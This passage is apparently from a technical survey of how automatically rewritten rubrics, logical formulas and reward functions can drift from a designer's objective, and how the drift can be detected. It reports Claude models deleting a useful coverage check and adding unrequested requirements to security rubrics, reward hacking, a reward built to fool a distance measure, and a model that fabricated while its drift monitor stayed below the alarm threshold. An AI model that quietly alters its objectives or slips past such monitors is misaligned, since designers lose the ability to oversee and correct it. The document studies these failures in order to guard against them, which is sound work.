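The replacement criteria also introduce new preferences. In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story contained the elements the user had requested. GPT-5.4 replaced the criterion for those elements with one that required the story to explain its supernatural events, although some writers prefer to leave a ghost unexplained. A script that identified the ghost as a fear of failure, without explaining the events, then scored zero.

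On 12 fixed measures of script quality, the best version of RARE averaged 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for training on fixed rubrics. GPT-5.4 also did this grading, so the result may partly reflect its biases, but human readers favored RARE too. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing their origin, and the majority preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the other in 13. The students did not judge whether the new criteria reflected what the user had asked for.

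Changing a rubric does not reliably help. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods with evolving rubrics to the same task, and both scored lower on average than the corresponding fixed rubric.

### Sharpening the old ranking

RACE keeps no permanent criteria. The same model alternates between learning to answer prompts and learning to write rubrics. For the second task, the program collects cases where the responses were varied but the old rubric gave them nearly equal scores. It takes the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses and measures the gap m between their scores under a new rubric. The new rubric's reward is

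m / max(|old gap|, 0.05), limited to the range from −1 to 1

This rewards the new rubric for preferring the same answer as the old one by a wider margin. Suppose the old rubric gave 0.52 to a bad answer and 0.50 to a good one. A new rubric that prefers the bad answer by 0.05 earns the full reward of 1, while one that corrects the mistake earns a negative reward. If the old scores were equal, a fixed rule picks which answer counts as better, and the program trains the rubric writer to favour that answer.

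The old ranking seems to be right often enough for the method to help. Chen and colleagues report that RACE averaged 73.0 on eight reasoning, coding and knowledge benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for a method that alternates on a fixed schedule. RACE's rubrics also scored higher on two benchmarks that test how well a judge tells better answers from worse ones (35.0 against 32.2, and 49.2 against 46.0). But RACE uses no human labels in training, so nothing would correct a preference that the model and its old rubrics shared.

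### Giving the reviser a memory

AMARIS puts the fewest limits on edits. During training, a language model can create, rewrite, delete, merge, split or reweight criteria. Before each edit, it can look up earlier analyses of responses from the model being trained, including any signs of reward hacking, and records of what previous edits were meant to achieve.

Such a record might have saved the coverage check that Opus deleted, because Opus could have looked up why the check was there. But AMARIS mostly stores its language models' own analysis. If those models took the absence of repair advice for a weakness, the memory would supply that opinion again at later edits. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rubric quality is "not formally guaranteed", and no people took part in their study.

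On HealthBench, changing one shared rubric throughout training raised the score from 33.7 to 35.5. Wu and colleagues then froze the final version of the rubric and trained a new model on it from the start. That model also scored 35.5, and on six other benchmarks the frozen version kept most of the improvement. This may be the more useful result for a designer worried about drift, because she can read and correct a frozen rubric before any model trains on it.

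## How can an unnoticed change of objective be detected?

A designer can read a rewritten specification and still miss a change of objective. When Opus deleted the coverage check from a security rubric, the edit looked like tidying up, and AutoSpec can shrink bay A without changing the formula's text. A designer who keeps the original can instead compare what the two versions accept or reward. How much this comparison reveals depends on the form of the specification.

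### Runs that only one formula accepts

For logical formulas, the comparison can be exact. Let φ be the original and φ′ the rewrite. Software turns each formula into an automaton and searches for two kinds of run:

lost: satisfies φ but not φ′

gained: satisfies φ′ but not φ

If neither search finds a run, the formulas are equivalent. If they find only lost runs, the rewrite is a refinement. If they find any gained run, it is a weakening.

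Suppose a program changes "reach bay A or bay B, and never enter the walkway" to "reach bay A, and stay off the walkway until the parcel has been scanned". The change loses runs that the original accepted, such as a delivery to bay B that avoids the walkway. It also gains runs that the original rejected, such as one in which the robot scans its parcel, crosses the walkway and reaches bay A. A soundness proof like AutoSpec's guarantees only that no runs are gained, so the designer also needs to search for lost runs to learn that bay B is no longer allowed.

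Each search usually returns only one example, so it can miss others. After seeing the delivery to bay B, she can search again for lost runs that end at bay A. The software finds one in which the parcel is delivered without ever being scanned, because "until" in standard temporal logic also requires the event to happen eventually. The rewrite has made scanning compulsory, which its English version doesn't make clear.

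The search compares only the formulas, so if both versions contain at_A, it finds no difference, even if at_A now covers only half the bay. The designer can fix this by giving the two regions different names and telling the software that the new one lies inside the old one. The search then finds a run in which the robot stops in the part that was cut off. It may also return runs that no robot could make, such as a jump from a shelf to a bay. A map of possible moves rules these out, but a mistake in the map can hide a real difference.

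### Rules that never apply

A robot can also satisfy a rule because the situation the rule covers never arises. Suppose the rule is "whenever a person is on the walkway, the robot stops at the next step", and a program changes it to apply only when "the robot is empty" as well. If every robot carries a parcel, each one satisfies the new rule vacuously, whether or not it stops for people.

Software tests for this by replacing the required response with "false", a condition that can never hold. The rule "Whenever a person is on the walkway and the robot is empty, false" holds only on runs where that situation never occurs. If every recorded run satisfies this rule, none of them shows whether the robot would stop. The test for well-separated specifications makes the same substitution.

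A vacuous pass is not always a fault, since a rule about fire alarms should rarely apply. A sudden drop in how often a rule applies is more suspicious. If the original rule applied in 40 of 1,000 recorded runs and the new one applies in none, somebody should review the edit. The test also works when the formula hasn't changed but the robot has learned to avoid the situation the rule covers.

### EPIC, a distance between rewards

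Reward functions score runs rather than accepting or rejecting them, and almost any edit changes some of their numbers. Many of these changes are harmless, including rescaling and potential-based shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores both and that the BIRD researchers later used. It is computed from the two reward functions, the discount factor and a sample of moves. The distance is 0 if the rewards agree on the sample apart from these harmless changes, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

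The calculation first removes any shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If ρ is the correlation between the two corrected rewards over the sample, the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Suppose a warehouse has only three places: the hall, the walkway and the bay. The robot can move between any two or stay where it is, and the sample contains all nine moves equally often. A move that ends at the bay earns 1, one that ends on the walkway earns −1, and one that ends in the hall earns 0. Let γ be 0.9.

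Suppose a program adds shaping with a potential of 10 at the bay and 0 elsewhere. A move from the hall to the bay now earns 9 more than before. The three averaged terms change by −6.3, −3 and +0.3, a total of −9, so the corrected reward stays the same. The changes cancel in this way for every move, so the distance is 0.

Now suppose the program deletes the walkway penalty instead. These rewards depend only on where a move ends, so the correction just subtracts a constant from each. The correlation is 0.87 and the distance is 0.26. The same deletion looks much smaller if few of the sampled moves end on the walkway:

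| Sampled moves that end on the walkway | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| one third | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 |
| none | 0 |

(The other moves end equally often in the hall and at the bay.)

Comparing rewards directly can reveal a difference that watching a trained agent would miss. In one example by Gleave and colleagues, two rewards for a small grid have the same best policy when the agent always moves where it intends. The distance between the rewards is still 0.27, because on slippery ground one of them makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile.

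### A reward built to fool the distance

Gleave and colleagues also tested EPIC on a reward they had designed to make it fail. In their task, an agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. The reward, called Mirage, matched the true one everywhere except near a remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal.

The distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 over runs by an agent moving at random and 0.00005 over runs by an expert. But agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 under the true reward, while agents trained on the true reward scored −5.2. On the random runs, Mirage was also closer to the true reward than a learned reward whose agents scored −5.5, which had a distance of 0.036.

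A mixture of expert and random moves gave a distance of 0.397. The expert moves often took the agent round the wall, and the random ones led it off the direct path and near the hidden spot. For this reason, Gleave and colleagues recommend a sample that covers all plausible moves. They knew where the spot was, but a designer checking an automatic rewrite would not know where to look.

They also proved a bound on the loss from using the best policy for the rewrite instead of the best policy for the original:

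loss ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the typical size of the original reward. K is large enough that neither policy makes any move more than K times as often as that move appears in the sample. If a policy makes a move that the sample lacks, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

Even with a good sample, the bound can be too loose to be useful. In the three-place warehouse, K is 9, and deleting the penalty gives a bound of about 300. No two policies there can differ by more than 20, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.017. EPIC is therefore better for ranking edits than for certifying a single edit.

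### STARC and what the robot can actually do

EPIC ignores which moves are possible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's averages therefore include situations outside a learned reward's training data, where its values are unreliable. Impossible moves can also hide a real difference between rewards. Two rewards might disagree about every possible move but both give a million points for an impossible jump. If the sample includes that jump, their correlation is close to 1.

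STARC distances take the environment into account. One version has three steps:

1. Replace R(s, a, s′) with the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states, where V(s) is the total that a randomly moving robot would collect from s.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, so that rescaling has no effect.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

*STARC* proves that the distance d limits how much harm a rewrite can do. If the new reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ loses, under the original reward, at most

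U · (best value − worst value) · d

where U is a constant. It also proves a lower limit of the same form, so for some pair of policies the loss really is that large, up to a constant factor. A small distance is thus both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. EPIC has neither property when the loss is measured in this way.

In the three-place warehouse, deleting the walkway penalty gives a STARC distance of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 2, which matches EPIC's 0.26 out of 1. If a locked gate blocks the walkway, the STARC distance drops to 0 because no policy can go there, while EPIC still gives 0.26 with the same sample. The zero is correct only until somebody opens the gate, so the designer has to repeat the calculation whenever the building changes.

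Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The distance is harder to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimate was 0.90 for two rewards that differed only by shaping, whose true distance is 0, and 1.38 for a random reward. The estimates ranked the two cases correctly, but a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged a harmless edit. A designer could first measure an edit she knows to be harmless and set the threshold above that value.

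The designer should measure each rewrite against the original rather than the previous version. Twenty rewrites that each shift the objective by an EPIC distance of 0.02 in the same direction end up almost 0.4 from the original, although each change would be too small to attract attention.

### Correlating a rubric's scores

A similar measure exists for rubrics. Shan and Shao suggest freezing a varied set of responses and scoring them again as training goes on. The drift of criterion c at round t is

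Drift(c, t) = 1 − corr(sₜ, s₀)

where s₀ and sₜ are the scores at the start and at round t. They meant it for criteria whose wording stays the same while the judge or the responses change. With a fixed judge, a designer could use it on criteria that a program has reworded. Shan and Shao say that nobody has yet validated the measure in practice.

The drift measure has at least two weaknesses. One is that it depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a criterion becoming stricter. Suppose four reports score 9, 8, 7 and 6 under the old criterion and 7, 6, 5 and 4 under the new one. The order is the same, so the drift is 0, but with a pass mark of 7, three reports passed before and only one passes now. Opus made this kind of change when it added requirements to the hand-written security rubric.

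The correlation is also undefined if every response gets the same score, as happened with the coverage check in the environments that Opus saw. For yes-or-no rubrics, it is simpler to count how many responses changed from pass to fail and how many from fail to pass. This count would still miss a change to the coverage check if the set had no report with the flaw that the check is meant to catch.

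### Which check made the difference?

Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value to measure how much each check in a rubric is responsible for the verdicts, which counting verdicts doesn't show. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the checks, and an output must pass all of them.

If we add the checks to an empty rubric in random order, a report starts to fail at the first check it doesn't meet. Each of its n failed checks is equally likely to come first, so each gets 1/n of the responsibility and the other checks get none. Exact Shapley values usually take a very long time to compute, but here a single pass over the judge's answers is enough.

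For a flawed report, the share counts as credit. For a correct report, it counts as blame. Asgari and colleagues give an example with four checks and five reports:

| Report | Label | Failed checks | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | flawed | A | 1 credit |
| R2 | flawed | A, B | 1/2 credit |
| R3 | flawed | B, C, D | 1/3 credit |
| R4 | correct | D | 1 blame |
| R5 | correct | none | none |

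Check A has a total credit of 1.5, B has 0.83, and C and D have 0.33 each. A also has a *unique catch* because R1 fails no other check, so deleting A would let R1 pass. Deleting B or C alone would change no verdict. Deleting D would let the correct report R4 pass, and R3 would still fail B and C. But if somebody has deleted both B and C, D is the only check that R3 fails, so the software has to recalculate after each edit.

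Asgari and colleagues used this method to examine the checks that Claude models had deleted while reviewing the security rubrics. Of the 186 deleted checks, 78 were useful because each had a unique catch, and only 2 were causing any correct reports to fail.

A check may score zero because it is useless or because none of the labelled reports contains the flaw it is meant to detect.

### Gates that accept or reject an edit

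Asgari and colleagues also tested three gates, which are automatic rules for deciding whether an edit takes effect.

| Gate | Rule | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| regression | reject the whole revision if, on 36 labelled reports, it loses two correct passes, two catches or any unanticipated omission | it accepted a revision that changed no verdict on those reports but cut correct reports passed elsewhere from 96% to 71% |
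| provenance | freeze checks that came from people or labels, and block new checks that fail more than half of all reports | it let in harmful checks that failed fewer reports |
| Shapley | block deletions that lose a unique catch, additions that carry blame, and rewrites that do either kind of harm | it allowed deletion of the coverage check, so the share of unanticipated omissions caught fell to 25–50% |

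The Shapley gate failed on the coverage check because each environment had only one report with an unanticipated omission. To keep the test fair, the researchers hid each report's label while choosing the rubric that would grade it. Hiding that one report's label removed the only evidence that the check was useful.

Combining the Shapley and provenance gates protected the rubrics in both directions. Asgari and colleagues applied both gates to the ten series of revisions in which models could add or tighten checks. In nine, the final rubric was within 5 percentage points of its starting quality. In the tenth, Sonnet had reworded the coverage check so heavily that the software classified it as new, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75% to 58%.

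The regression gate also kept nine of the ten at their starting quality, but only by rejecting every revision. It had less information, since its labels came from four environments and the test used the other eight, while the Shapley gate had labels from the environment under review.

Leaving the rubric unchanged would have preserved its quality in all ten cases, so a gate is worth having only if it lets improvements through. One clear improvement came on the RAGTruth dataset, where, with a fixed number of checks, the Shapley gate alone raised the share of faithful outputs passed from 71% to 86% and the share of unfaithful outputs caught from 89% to 93%. The combined gate blocked this improvement because it had frozen all ten checks that came from labels.

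How well a gate works also depends on where its labelled examples come from. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for harmful rubric edits that would pass validation. The worst lowered a judge's accuracy on a different set of examples by 27.9 percentage points. Ordinary revisions aren't designed to cause harm, so their effect would usually be smaller.

### Tests written by the model itself

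Labelled examples take time to collect. Asgari and colleagues tried having a language model write them for the model-drafted security rubric that passed only 6% of correct reports. The model wrote test reports and labelled which ones should pass. A judge then graded the reports with the rubric, and the model revised the rubric wherever the judge's verdicts differed from its labels.

The verdicts agreed on at least 71 of the 72 tests in every round, but after three rounds the rubric still failed 94% of the correct reports. The model had treated repair advice as part of a good report and included it in the reports intended to pass. The rubric also required this advice, so the tests could not expose the mistake.

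A different model might have written different tests, but all three Claude models that revised the hand-written rubric added requirements for repair advice. Agreement between a rubric and its tests is therefore weak evidence that the objective is unchanged if similar models wrote both.

### Drift in the outputs

Some monitors look at a system's outputs instead of its specification. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, describe one for language models that repeatedly criticise and revise their own answers. Their Goal Drift Index compares each answer with the model's first answer to the same task:

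GDI = 0.38 · meaning + 0.29 · distribution + 0.21 · structure + 0.12 · vocabulary

The meaning term is the distance between numerical representations of the two texts. The distribution term compares recent answers as a group with the earlier ones. The structure term covers features such as length and lists, and the vocabulary term compares word frequencies. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 to examples that people had labelled as drifting or not.

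It is sensible to compare each new answer with the first one rather than the one before it, because small changes then add up. But the index measures how much the text has changed, which may have little to do with the objective. Turning a security report into a bulleted list raises the index, while changing "the payroll folder is public" to "the payroll folder is not public" barely affects it, even though the report is now wrong.

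The published results suggest the same problem. On 63 tasks that tested truthfulness, the model broke the written rules 170 times, including 91 fabrications. The average index on those tasks was 0.354, well below the threshold.

Sahoo and colleagues did not run the model without the monitor, so the experiment can't show that monitoring prevented any drift. They also report conflicting figures for the share of tasks on which the answers settled down (27.5% and 91.5%) and for the number of tasks used to set the thresholds (6 and 18). They acknowledge that the index would not reveal a fault present from the start. If a program rewrites a designer's specification, the index could at most prompt the designer to look more closely.

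### How many cases are enough?

The simplest check is to apply both versions of a specification to the same random cases and see where the verdicts differ. If an edit changes a proportion p of verdicts, the chance that n cases include no change is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an edit that changes 1% of verdicts, a 95% chance of seeing at least one change requires

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 299. A handy approximation is 3/p, so an edit that changes one verdict in a thousand needs about 3,000 cases. With only 36 cases, as in the regression gate's test set, the chance of seeing a 1% change is about 30%.

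This takes less work than labelling all 300 cases. Software compares the verdicts, and the designer looks only at the three or so that changed. For each one, she decides which version was right, which also tells her whether the edit moved the specification towards her intent or away from it.

A language-model judge makes the comparison noisier. When Asgari and colleagues had a judge apply the same rubric twice, up to 3.2% of its answers to individual checks changed. At that rate, one check applied to 300 cases could produce about ten changes unrelated to the edit. Repeating the judgement several times on each changed case would remove many of these false alarms. Formulas evaluated by ordinary software don't have this problem.

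### Looking for rare cases on purpose

Testing an edit on random cases shows how often it matters, but not how serious its effects are. The cases also usually come from the current system, so they leave out places the current robot never visits, such as the floor behind the service door.

For formulas, the two-way search already solves this, because it finds any difference, however rare. For rewards, the designer can put the old and new rewards on the same scale and train a second robot to maximize the new reward minus the old one. If the program deleted the walkway penalty, this robot goes straight to the walkway. If the program only added potential-based shaping, every policy earns the same total from the difference, so the robot has nothing to exploit.

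This search can fail for the same reason that ordinary training does. With Mirage, the difference is zero everywhere except near the hidden spot, so the robot would get no guidance until it happened to reach it. Starting its runs from many places would help, but finding no difference would not prove that the objective is unchanged.

To test a revised rubric, someone can take a correct output and break one requirement at a time. For example, a security report might fail to mention the missing log, or place the payroll folder in the wrong account. To test the coverage check, they add a new weakness to the environment and leave the report unchanged. If the revised rubric passes any of these outputs, it has lost a requirement. Asgari and colleagues recommend keeping at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw in each environment, which would have helped the Shapley gate protect the coverage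 check.

The designer should keep these deliberate cases separate from the random ones, because a test set made mostly of flawed outputs favours a rubric that rejects nearly everything. Asgari and colleagues calculated that their model-drafted rubric would be 89% accurate on a set where nine reports in ten were flawed, but 52% accurate, which is close to chance, on a set with equal numbers of flawed and sound reports.
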